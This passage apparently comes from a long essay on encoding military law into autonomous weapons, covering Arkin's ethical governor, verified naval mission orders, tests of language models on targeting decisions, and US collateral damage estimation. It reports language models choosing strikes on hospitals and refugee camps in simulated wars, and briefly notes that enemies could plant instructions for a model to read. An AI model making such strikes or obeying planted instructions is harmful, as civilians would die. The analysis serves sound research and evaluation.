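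Prohibitions have the opposite default. As written, a prohibition blocks an attack only when its condition is true, so a hospital missing from the map does not prevent an attack. The Mode 5 interlock on USS Gettysburg had the same weakness, because it stopped a missile only if a friendly reply arrived. A more cautious governor could require recent confirmation that no hospital is nearby, but it could then rarely fire in poorly mapped areas.

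### A gathering in a cemetery

One published scenario re-enacts an event the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone flies over a kill zone that contains a cemetery and identifies a gathering of enemy fighters there. Its controller proposes an attack, and the governor checks the constraints.

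| Constraint | Type and origin | Does its condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack outside the mission's boundaries | Prohibition, ROE | No, the target is inside the kill zone |
| Do not attack cultural property | Prohibition, law of war | Yes, the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark |
| Do not attack civilian hospitals | Prohibition, law of war | No, the hospital is in another kill zone |
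| Attack enemy targets in the kill zone | Obligation, ROE | Yes, but the governor has already blocked the attack |

One prohibition is enough, so the drone holds fire and flies on. This matches what the American military did in 2006.

But the coded condition differs from the rule it is meant to express. The constraint's written explanation forbids attacks on cultural property, while the software tests whether the target has been identified and is near a cultural landmark. Somebody had to replace "attacking" with "near" and decide how near. The result is stricter than the law, which protects the property but does not give fighters immunity for standing beside it. Civilian mourners would be a separate reason to hold fire. Because the constraint lists the laws of war as its origin, a commander might think that nobody may relax it, even though a programmer chose part of it.

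The prototype treats the ban on attacking hospitals as absolute, but under the Fourth Geneva Convention a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning. A programmer could add this exception in a few minutes, but it would be much harder for the software to recognize that the enemy is using a hospital this way and has ignored a warning.

### Choosing the weapon

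An attack that passes the test goes to a routine for proportionality. It draws on a principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, that attackers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths as well as not intend them. The routine works as follows:

1. Take the most effective weapon against this target.
2. Consider every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, and discard any that would break a prohibition.
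3. Estimate the casualties and damage to buildings for each remaining point, and keep the point with the least.
4. If that harm is under the ceiling, attack from there. If not, go back to step 2 with the next most effective weapon.
5. If no weapons are left, do not attack.

The ceiling depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The routine allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's group made up these values for the demonstration and described them as purely hypothetical. The published table doesn't define "low", "medium" or "high" by number of deaths, and it sets no upper limit at level 5. The law forbids excessive harm however important the target is, so it has no equivalent of level 5.

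People therefore judge how much civilian harm would be excessive when they fill in the table and grade the target. The software only estimates the harm and compares it with their judgement. How anyone should weigh lives against military advantage is a separate problem.

In a second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The necessity level is 2. The routine selects a 500-pound bomb, the GBU-12, and shifts the release point until neither building would be damaged. The people in the taxi might still die, but the governor classifies that as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

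The drone was also carrying four Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire has a 20 percent chance but endangers civilians only within 20 feet. The routine stops at the first weapon under the ceiling, so it did not try the missiles, which might have spared the taxi. If each shot were independent, four Hellfires would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁴).

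Commanders could reasonably disagree about whether to give up 31 points of effectiveness to save the people in a taxi. The duty to take precautions requires somebody to consider that trade-off, but in the prototype the order of the search had already determined the outcome.

### Signatures and overrides

A second program, the responsibility advisor, records who has accepted responsibility for the robot. Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, and picks a mission that a commander has approved. The program displays the mission's obligations one at a time, each with news stories about similar cases, and the operator has to accept every obligation. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's last training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the constraints to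 the governor.

During the mission, the operator can overrule the governor, either to stop an attack or to fire. One person can stop an attack at once, but firing against the governor's decision takes codes from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each constraint that the attack would violate. The system then logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. In Arkin and colleagues' view, an operator who overrides the governor to fire turns the robot from an autonomous weapon into an extension of a human soldier, and takes on all the responsibility that follows. They generally advise against such overrides, and suggest it may be wise to leave the option out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

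The proposed override logic creates a hazard because it uses an exclusive-or, so an override reverses whatever the governor's output is. Suppose the operator uses it to stop an attack that the governor has permitted. If the target then drives up to a hospital, the governor's output changes to "do not fire". If the override is still active, it would reverse that too and permit the shot. The two-person check should prevent this, but separate "stop" and "fire" signals would remove the hazard.

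### What the demonstrations tested

The demonstrations all ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator. They showed that the governor could block a forbidden attack and find a release point that avoided two buildings, provided it had the right facts. People had supplied nearly all of those facts, including the positions of the landmarks, the blast radii, the necessity level and the ceiling. The drone did not have to distinguish fighters from mourners with a real camera, and no enemy was trying to fool it.

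The test of the responsibility advisor was even smaller. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two missions, and the program displayed the right rules. One mission was based on video of an American Apache helicopter crew who fired on three insurgents planting a bomb, killed two and were then told to kill the third, who was wounded. For that mission, the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded. In 2009, experiments were still under way to test whether users who see such rules obey them more often. Arkin and colleagues described their constraints as a proof of concept that might not capture what a battlefield requires.

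### The facts the governor needs

Critics have focused on what the simulations left out. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, argues that no sensor can reliably tell civilians from combatants, especially when fighters wear no uniform. The governor does not answer this objection, because Arkin's group designed it to act on accurate identifications, which they openly assumed would become possible despite the fog of war.

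The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 shows how much the governor depends on this assumption. A governor in that battery would have received the statement that an anti-radiation missile was approaching. No prohibition would have applied and the ROE called for self-defence, so the governor would have let the battery fire. The certainty threshold would have helped only if the classifier's confidence had fallen below it.

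Arkin expected sensors and shared intelligence to improve, and image recognition has improved enormously since 2009. But much of that improvement came from neural networks, a kind of machine learning that Arkin and colleagues kept out of the governor's ethical components so that people could inspect and correct each rule. A modern version would apply those readable rules to the output of a network whose workings are far harder to inspect.

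### Law as a list, and who answers for it

The philosopher Peter Asaro pointed out in 2007 that a robot which reproduces existing rules enforces a particular morality. Arkin and colleagues accept this and reply that the morality comes from international conventions. The cemetery scenario suggests that the reply is only partly right, because the programmers had to settle points that the conventions leave open. Asaro later argued that applying the law to a killing takes human judgement, which a program cannot replace. This objection is weak for a rule such as an area boundary, but stronger for a term such as "excessive", which the prototype defined using an invented table.

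The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. He argued that it would be unjust to blame a commander who could not control the robot. Andreas Matthias had earlier described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because their operators cannot predict what they will do. Arkin's reply to both is the responsibility advisor, which requires named people to accept each rule before the mission. The governor also does not learn during the mission. If a robot obeys an order because it cannot recognize that the order is unlawful, Arkin and his colleagues say the people who designed, deployed and commanded it are responsible.

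This would help investigators, but it is less convincing as an answer to Sparrow. An operator can truthfully accept a rule against attacking hospitals without knowing how often the software fails to recognize one, and typing their name gives them no more control over the error. Operators who must tick a long list of boxes before every mission may also stop reading them.

The governor might also lead forces to use autonomous weapons in places where they would otherwise have held back. A minister who hears that a drone has an ethical governor may approve it for use in a city, even though the published demonstrations involved simple scenes and near-perfect information. But if a force is going to use the drone there anyway, adding a governor that can only block attacks should reduce the harm. Its value therefore depends partly on whether commanders treat it as a last safeguard or as a reason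 to relax area limits and human checks.

In 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they could meet legal standards, but he did not support an outright ban, because he thought the technology might eventually save civilians. He and Sharkey therefore agreed that such weapons were not ready, but disagreed about whether to expect that they ever would be and what to do in the meantime. Arkin's standard also compares robots with soldiers, so a governed robot could make many mistakes and still pass if soldiers in the same situations made more. No published test of the governor has made that comparison.

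### Refusing an order

A machine that can block its own controller can also block a human order. Arkin and colleagues answer "an unequivocal yes" to whether a robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order, because soldiers too must obey only lawful orders. In the Apache case, a robot with this ability would have refused to shoot the wounded man.

The Army project also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, by Arkin and Moshkina, introduced the survey while it was still under way, and the final report summarizes the answers. Arkin reports that 59 percent would let an autonomous robot refuse an order it found unethical, and that 66 percent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. But 56 percent rejected letting an autonomous robot take human life at all, and 69 percent thought robots would make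 wars easier to start. The typical respondent was a young, educated Western man who liked technology, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion in general.

Grimal and Pollard would give machines much more room to refuse. Their proposed "robot rules of engagement" would require a machine to keep rechecking the target and the proportionality of the attack, and to look for signs that a human order came from revenge or self-preservation. It should reject an order that shows such an error, even if the order complies with IHL. They would keep this manageable by dividing the work among modules that each make one determination. They also think the duty to take precautions will oblige future commanders to use such machines and respect their refusals.

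Arkin's governor only has to check whether an attack breaks a stored rule, whereas Grimal and Pollard's machine would have to infer a commander's motives. They assume future systems capable enough to count, at first sight, as conscious. Their machine would also need a standard for refusing orders, and these standards differ between countries. They explain that an American soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. A machine built to the German standard could refuse orders that an American officer expects soldiers to follow.

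Grimal and Pollard compare a weapon's refusal to fire with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake by lowering the nose. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. In the two crashes before the grounding, which killed 346 people, the system relied on a faulty reading from one sensor and kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. A weapon that wrongly refuses to fire is usually less dangerous. If a drone hunting for convoys wrongly holds fire, it loses a target, and somebody can try again the next day. A ship under missile attack may not have another chance, so a governor that errs only towards holding fire suits the drone far better than the ship.

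## Later attempts: machine-readable orders and language models

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor checked an attack just before the weapon fired. A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School moved most of the checking to before launch. A commander writes the whole mission as a series of goals with limits attached, and software searches the orders for gaps and contradictions while people can still correct them. This method can give firm guarantees, but only for rules that a program can test. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tested language models, which can take a rule in a lawyer's wording and apply it to a situation described in text. These models accept any rule, but nobody can prove how they will apply it.

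### Orders that people and machines can both read

The naval project grew out of work on robot submarines. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the missile maker Raytheon, traces it to Phoenix, a 600-pound vehicle that the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s. An onboard logic program used a set of rules and facts to determine what Phoenix should do. It ran well, but the team realized that nobody can, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. Phoenix's successor, Aries, used simpler logic with a limited number of steps, so the team could check every possible outcome of a mission.

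Neither vehicle had ethical constraints. When the team began adding them in the 2010s, each step could not only succeed or fail but also stop because continuing would break a constraint.

People write these missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which has a fixed vocabulary of goals such as "search", "rendezvous" and "transit". Each goal specifies a place and the next goal. A constraint can apply to one goal or the whole mission. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, gives no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples. When permission is required, a person has to make the decision.

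Ordinary reasoning software then checks the orders against an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they may relate to each other. This one covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and includes rules such as "a mission starts with exactly one goal" and "a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can recognize every constraint in it". Using these rules, the software can find contradictions that a tired planner might miss.

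### A search at sea

Brutzman and Blais (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a set of conference slides, print a short mission for a robot submarine. It has five goals:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to goal 2 | Go to goal 3 |
| 2. Take an environmental sample in area A | Go to goal 3 | Go to goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Go to goal 4 | Go to goal 4 |
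| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | Go to goal 5 | Go to goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort the mission |

A fuller version of the mission adds six constraints. Throughout the mission, the submarine must know its position accurately enough, have all its safety equipment working, and be able to detect vessels within 5,000 metres. Its mission systems must work during the first three goals. Until it heads home, it must stay 1,000 metres to the side of any shipping lane or at least 20 metres deep. It must also keep 1,000 metres away from any vessel it detects. If it is about to break a constraint while searching area A, it gives up the search, skips the sample and area B, and goes to meet the other vehicle.

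Before launch, these orders go through several checks. The first catches errors of form, such as a misspelt goal or a missing coordinate. Next, the software turns the orders into short statements, such as "if goal 1 fails, goal 3 follows", and tests them against the ontology. It looks for goals that the submarine can never reach, goals that lead nowhere, and tasks or constraints that the chosen vehicle can't handle.

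A person can then rehearse the mission at a keyboard. The program gives a goal, the person types whether it succeeded, failed or ran into a constraint, and the program gives what comes next. If goals can only succeed or fail, this mission can unfold in 18 ways. Including constraints raises the number but keeps it below 100, so a planner could go through every one. The last check is a simulation that includes the physics of the vehicle and the water.

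The ontology check has its own weakness, which Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) describe in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*. Their ontology language treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. If a rule requires every mission to have a starting goal and the planner hasn't named one, the software can therefore infer that one exists instead of warning the planner. The team was considering another standard to fix this.

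### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property in every possible run, including untested ones. Brutzman and colleagues say their framework can show that a vehicle will comply with its constraints in every possible run of a mission. This guarantee depends on certain assumptions, most importantly that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognize when it is about to break a constraint.

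A little notation shows how much depends on this assumption. Let B mean that a breach is about to happen, R that the vehicle reports one, and S that it stops. The checks can prove

R ⇒ S

so whenever the vehicle reports a coming breach, it stops. The commander wants

B ⇒ S

so whenever a breach is really coming, the vehicle stops. To get from one to the other, the commander also needs B ⇒ R, and no check of the orders can supply it. It depends on the sensors and on the software that interprets them. For a depth limit, a good pressure gauge nearly provides it. For a rule against attacking hospital ships, the vehicle has to know a hospital ship when it detects one.

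The hardest of the four missions in the 2020 report involves this problem. An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts to the signals at once and attacks the ship, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other, the robots check the signals against other evidence of the ship's identity and need a commander's permission to use lethal force. They hold fire, report the threat and start looking for the real enemy.

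The team wrote both sets of orders and the enemy's plan, so the result illustrates good practice but doesn't test it. Software can confirm before launch that the second set of orders allows no attack that bypasses the commander, but not that the commander will recognize the trick.

Confirming the route to launch is still very useful. Rehearsing every combination of mode and launcher status for the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 would have shown that the battery could go from "ready" to launch without a human decision.

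### What the group has run

Aries carried out missions with success and failure branches in the open water of Monterey Bay. The published results for missions with the third ending come from simulation. By 2020 the team had displayed all four missions in its simulator and stepped through one of them, an eight-phase mission to recover a sailor overboard, with a person supplying the outcomes. In another mission a robot follows a drifting lifeboat, and in another it defends a merchant ship from pirates. Brutzman and colleagues wrote that they still needed to demonstrate the full method on every mission.

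The Naval Postgraduate School's project web page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, likewise cites simulation playback as its demonstration. Brutzman's flyer for the project, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, lists field experiments as something the group was working towards. The simulations are reasonable evidence that the orders work as logic. They provide little evidence about B ⇒ R, because a simulator or a person at a keyboard signals to the program when a constraint is at stake.

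The 2020 report proposes to close some of this gap by qualifying robots the way the Navy qualifies sailors. A vehicle would start with lifesaving tasks close to its ship, then perform them at long range. After that it could qualify for missions that may need lethal force, and finally for missions against an enemy trying to deceive it. A demanding version of the last qualification would measure how often the vehicle identifies objects correctly.

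### Sixty-eight attacks, nineteen lawful targets

Suppose a drone follows a verified set of orders exactly. One constraint forbids it to attack anything it hasn't identified as a lawful target. The search area holds 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. The drone's classifier is right 95 percent of the time, both for lawful targets and for other objects.

- Of the 20 lawful targets, it flags 20 × 0.95 = 19 and misses one.
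- Of the 980 other objects, it flags 980 × 0.05 = 49.

The drone attacks 68 objects, and 49 of them, or 72 percent, are wrong targets. Its log would show no breach, because all 68 had the identification the orders required.

As with the tank recognizer in the desert, the result depends on how common lawful targets are. If p is their share of all the objects and a is the classifier's accuracy, then

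share of attacks that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

With the accuracy fixed at 95 percent, this gives:

| Lawful targets per 1,000 objects | Lawful targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

A city belongs near the top of the table, and a missile attack on a warship in the open sea belongs near the bottom.

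The mix of enemy and civilian vessels in an area can also change during a mission, so an area limit protects civilians only while they stay out of the area. In a patch of sea with nine enemy warships and one fishing boat, for example, about 0.6 percent of the attacks would be wrong. If 500 more fishing boats sail in, the figure rises to 75 percent, even though the weapon and its orders haven't changed.

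Better classification helps, but the required accuracy is very high. With 20 lawful targets among 1,000 objects, the classifier would have to be right about 99.9 percent of the time to keep wrong attacks to 5 percent of all attacks. Accuracy measured in a test may also fall in the field, as Maven's early results did in snow.

Adding a second check can reduce wrong attacks more than modestly improving the first. If another sensor, also 95 percent accurate, examines the 68 flagged objects and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, about 18 lawful targets and two or three other objects remain flagged. The share of attacks that are wrong falls to 12 percent, though the system misses one more lawful target. But if both sensors make the same errors, such as classifying a water tank on a truck as a rocket launcher, the second removes none of the 49 wrongly flagged objects.

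A commander who expects about 20 targets could add to the orders a constraint that stops the mission and calls for a person once the drone has flagged more than 25. The drone would reach that number long before it had searched the whole area. This rule needs only a counter, and the team's software could verify it. However, the drone might have attacked a dozen or more wrong objects before the mission stopped. Under a stricter version, the drone would survey the area first and attack only after someone had reviewed the total.

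A commander who knew these figures before launch would find it hard to claim to have done everything feasible to verify each target. So verified software doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful, but it does let investigators rule out a fault in the orders and focus on how the target was identified and on the decision to send the weapon there.

### Rules in ordinary sentences

Brutzman and Blais accept machine learning for classifying what sensors detect, if people apply it carefully, but consider it unsuitable for following ROE or the law of war. They object mainly that it finds statistical patterns, while these rules require human expertise and judgement. The fuller report of the same year allows that this might change, saying general AI reasoning was wrong for top-level control "at least at the present time".

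Language models have since become far more capable. A language model learns from a huge amount of text and responds to text with more text. It can use the word "excessive" without anyone first turning it into a number. An officer can give it the rule, the situation and a question, and it will return a decision with reasons. Three tests from 2025 and 2026 show how well models do this.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), the simplest of these attempts, tested models on military doctrine in a format close to an exam, with categories such as mission-specific ROE, positive identification and hostile intent. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and two other models scored above 93 percent in most categories. Weaker models, including Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, scored between 69 and 84 percent in most. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning in operations and on the treatment of detainees. *ARMOR 2025*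 infers from the high scores that the models have stable internal representations of the rules, but the scores measure only whether the models answered correctly.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on military decisions in 136 scenarios and scored whether the decisions complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 92 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31 percent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of all violations, strikes on protected sites for 27 percent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 percent. The best models' errors tended to be subtle, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. Small models often authorized strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

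If the score is the share of scenarios handled lawfully, the best model failed about 11 of the 136. The first day of the 2026 war with Iran had 1,000 targets, and the same failure rate would produce about 80 unlawful decisions. That estimate is probably too high, since benchmark writers look for difficult cases and most real targets are more routine.

The gap between large and small models matters more for autonomous weapons than for staff at a headquarters. A headquarters can use the best model available, but a drone that has lost its data link can use only the model it carries, which today is more likely to be a small one. The weapon that most needs legal judgement on board, because it has no link to a commander, then has the least capable model to provide it.

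### Ninety simulated wars

The third test examined how models act when they aren't asked about the law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each began with an invented country, Oceana, launching a surprise attack on another, Eastland. Copies of the same model ran all six countries in the region for 14 days. Every day, each country could send messages and choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from peace talks to air strikes.

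Five of the strikes hit civilian targets, such as a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential area. Another five hit "dual-use" targets with both military and civilian functions, such as a bridge or a power station, which may be lawful to attack depending on the circumstances.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
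| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Days with a civilian strike, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days could take 252 actions in a run, so civilian strikes were only a small part of what the models could do. But the menu described the strike on the refugee camp as causing extensive civilian harm, and the models sometimes chose it anyway, so civilian strikes were never errors in recognizing the target.

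The rise over time is the most worrying result. A short test would have missed most of it, since Gemini-2.5 chose no civilian strikes in the first four days. A model that passes a test of single questions may behave differently when it helps plan a campaign for weeks.

The set-up probably made the models look worse than they would under real orders. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. The models were instructed to treat their decisions as if they affected real lives, but the published instructions mention neither the law of war nor any ROE. One country was described as seeing military dominance as the clearest path to security. The study also didn't compare the models with people playing the same game, so it's unclear whether officers would have done better.

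GPT-4o, which appears in two of the three tests, scored above 93 percent in most categories of the doctrine exam but chose a civilian strike in about a third of the simulated wars. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still not apply it unless the rule is part of the task. In Drinkall's simulation, a simple encoded constraint would have prevented every civilian strike, because the menu labelled those targets and software could have removed them. It would not have removed the dual-use strikes, which need judgement.

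Newer models have superseded those used in all three tests. The doctrine exam's best scores came mostly from models released in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. Current models would probably do better on the same questions, but none of the three tests measures by how much. No model has taken Drinkall's test with its ROE written into the instructions, which would be a useful and inexpensive experiment.

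### Does this count as encoding legal judgement?

The experts in the study by Bruun and colleagues may still be right that nobody can translate some rules of IHL into technical indicators, since language models don't need such a translation. But a score of 92 percent on a set of legal scenarios is good evidence against the further conclusion people have often drawn, that software can't apply these rules at all. The stronger argument now is about how reliably a model applies the rules, and how anyone could measure that before using it in a war.

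The naval method still has the advantage that its orders are easier to verify in advance. Brutzman and colleagues note a tension between how much a set of orders can express and how much anyone can prove about it. Their search mission has fewer than 100 possible courses, few enough to check them all. A language model can receive an unlimited number of different descriptions, and a small change in wording may change its answer, so testers can only check a sample. An instruction to a language model to respect proportionality is therefore a weaker encoded constraint than an area limit, because its writers can't establish in advance when it will hold.

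Better legal reasoning also doesn't change how often targets are misidentified. A text scenario states that a building is a hospital, but a drone has to identify the building from an image. If its classifier reports a rocket launcher and the language model receives no other information, the model could approve all 49 of the wrong attacks even if its legal reasoning is sound.

Models that can examine images, maps and radio messages directly might catch some of those errors, but they also give an enemy more ways to deceive them. The enemy who disguises a hospital ship as a warship could also plant false messages for the model to read, or paint instructions to it on the roof of a truck. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy in the force, while different officers make different mistakes.

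Unfamiliar situations are harder to test for, because a tester has to think of them first. A new kind of weapon, or a militia that uses ambulances in a new way, may resemble little in the model's training text. An officer can stop and ask for more information. Testers could check whether a model does the same by leaving out a fact that the decision depends on and counting how often the model flags the omission.

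The reasons a model gives may also not be the ones that produced its decision. *WARBENCH* reports that no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although scenarios elsewhere were equally violent. The law doesn't change with the region, so something other than the law seems to have affected the refusals. Drinkall looked for similar effects using invented countries and found little difference between regions in strikes on civilian targets. But Gemini-2.5 made about 80 percent more strikes on dual-use targets when the war was in the Middle East than when it was in the South China Sea.

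Drinkall also collected the models' stated reasons, which had to be under 30 words, but left their analysis to future research. A tester can check such reasons by changing the facts they rely on. If a model's stated reason for refusing a strike is a school, the tester removes the school from the scenario and runs it again. If the model still refuses, the school was at least not the whole reason. Then the tester puts the school back and changes only the name of the country, which should make no difference. Officers' explanations would not always pass this test either, but a military lawyer can question an officer about a decision, and the officer is accountable for it.

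Until models pass such tests consistently, a cautious design would let a language model stop an attack but never authorize one. In the naval group's orders, this veto would be another way for a goal to end in a constraint, so planners could still rehearse every course of the mission. An enemy could exploit the veto by disguising rocket launchers as ambulances, and the force would lose some lawful targets.

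## Judging proportionality: casualty estimates, thresholds and experiments with officers

When researchers tested language models on military decisions, disproportionate force was the most common violation. Officers also find proportionality hard to judge. Armed forces already calculate part of it with a collateral damage estimate, a standardized forecast of the civilian harm from a planned strike, and software can do most of that calculation. But the law also requires someone to decide whether the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no accepted way to calculate that.

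### From a hazard area to a casualty count

The most detailed public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for planners across the US forces. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE, has its own manual, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014).

American analysts first confirm that someone has positively identified the target and that the ROE allow an attack on it. If they can't confirm both, they stop. Otherwise, they work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian buildings, vehicles and gathering places inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. If they find any, they move to the next level, which restricts the choice of weapon and normally shrinks the hazard area.

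| Level | Weapons under consideration | What the analysts measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | The distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound |
| 2 | Guided weapons only | The same |
| 3 | One type of warhead and fuze | The same |
| 4 | One type of warhead, usually set to explode underground or inside the target | The distance at which the blast would do less than 1% structural damage to a nearby building |
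| 5 | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | The number of civilian casualties |

The change at level 4 rests on the assumption that civilians are indoors. A buried bomb throws fewer fragments, so the main danger to people indoors is that the building will collapse on them. Each restriction also makes it harder to destroy the target. A bomb with a delay fuze, for example, may do less damage to the vehicles parked around a headquarters.

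Some targets need a casualty count whatever the earlier levels show. These include dual-use facilities and places where the enemy is holding human shields. For each affected building, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a building near the target, analysts use 0.25 if only the outer half of the hazard radius reaches it, and 1 if the inner half does. They take the number of people from regional tables that list separate figures for day, night and special events.

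Suppose a three-storey apartment block near a target measures 50 feet by 40, which gives 6,000 square feet of floor. Half of it lies within the outer part of the hazard area, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet. If the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six by night, the estimates are:

- Day: 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 2.
- Night: 3 × 6 × 0.25 = 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to 5.

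With a casualty factor of 1, the same figures would give 6 casualties by day and 18 by night. Under the instruction, casualties include the injured, so these estimates cover injuries as well as deaths.

A computer can do all of this quickly, but the Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the result as an exact count. The estimate leaves out people walking or driving past, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as from a hidden arms store. Analysts must tell the commander about the added risk if they have no image of the area from the past 90 days; a recent image would have shown the school in Minab, for example.

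According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Even a perfect casualty estimate would not prevent these incidents, because the analyst would be estimating the harm from a strike on the wrong target.

### A number that decides who decides

Under the 2015 instruction, the commander compares the casualty estimate with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, a number set in the ROE for the operation. If the estimate is at or below the cut-off, commanders in the field can decide on the strike themselves. In the example above, a cut-off of three would restrict them to attacking by day. If every estimate is above the cut-off, the strike needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless orders have delegated that authority.

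The cut-off therefore determines who has the authority to approve a strike, not whether the harm would be excessive. A strike above it can be lawful if the target is important enough, and a strike below it can still be unlawful. The instruction lists five questions for planners, and the last asks whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander has to decide. The part on casualty estimates repeats this question but omits the words about excessive harm, so the worksheet can only help planners work out whether a higher commander has to decide.

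This makes the cut-off hard to transfer to an autonomous weapon. An officer asks someone more senior when the estimate reaches the cut-off, and must still judge whether a strike below it is proportionate. A weapon that has lost its data link has nobody to ask, and its software has nothing else to check, so an estimate below the cut-off would be enough for it to fire.

Defense Daily traces the practice to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. Peter Gersten, who led the Predator drone cell that day, recalls that the drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. US Central Command later held a conference to agree on limits in advance, partly so that lawyers could not reopen the question during an attack. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during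 much of the Obama administration.

Gersten was later a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. He sometimes woke Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a higher limit, such as 15. Gersten says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If so, asking Austin took time without changing any of the decisions, although officers may have proposed fewer strikes that were hard to justify because they knew he would have to approve them.

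The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them effective or useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, disagreed, citing strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but commanders may also set higher values for harder battles in crowded cities, where more civilians are likely to be harmed whatever the value. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war against Islamic State, giving the group more time to commit atrocities.

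Casualty estimates continued after the cut-off ended. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes the casualty worksheet and the same series of instructions, though the version that replaced the 2015 text is classified.

The accuracy of the estimates is unclear. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners had used old census figures and that, without investigations on the ground, nobody compared forecasts with actual deaths. The Pentagon said so many things affect civilian casualties that isolating the effect of one tool generally isn't practical. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA strongly disagreed and said the Pentagon needed such statistics because predicted and actual harm differed.

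A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how wrong a casualty forecast can be. An American aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The commander who approved the strike didn't know civilians were there, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the previous two days. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused the strike if he had known. Software given the same information would also have missed the civilians and the explosives.

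### Why proportionality resists a formula

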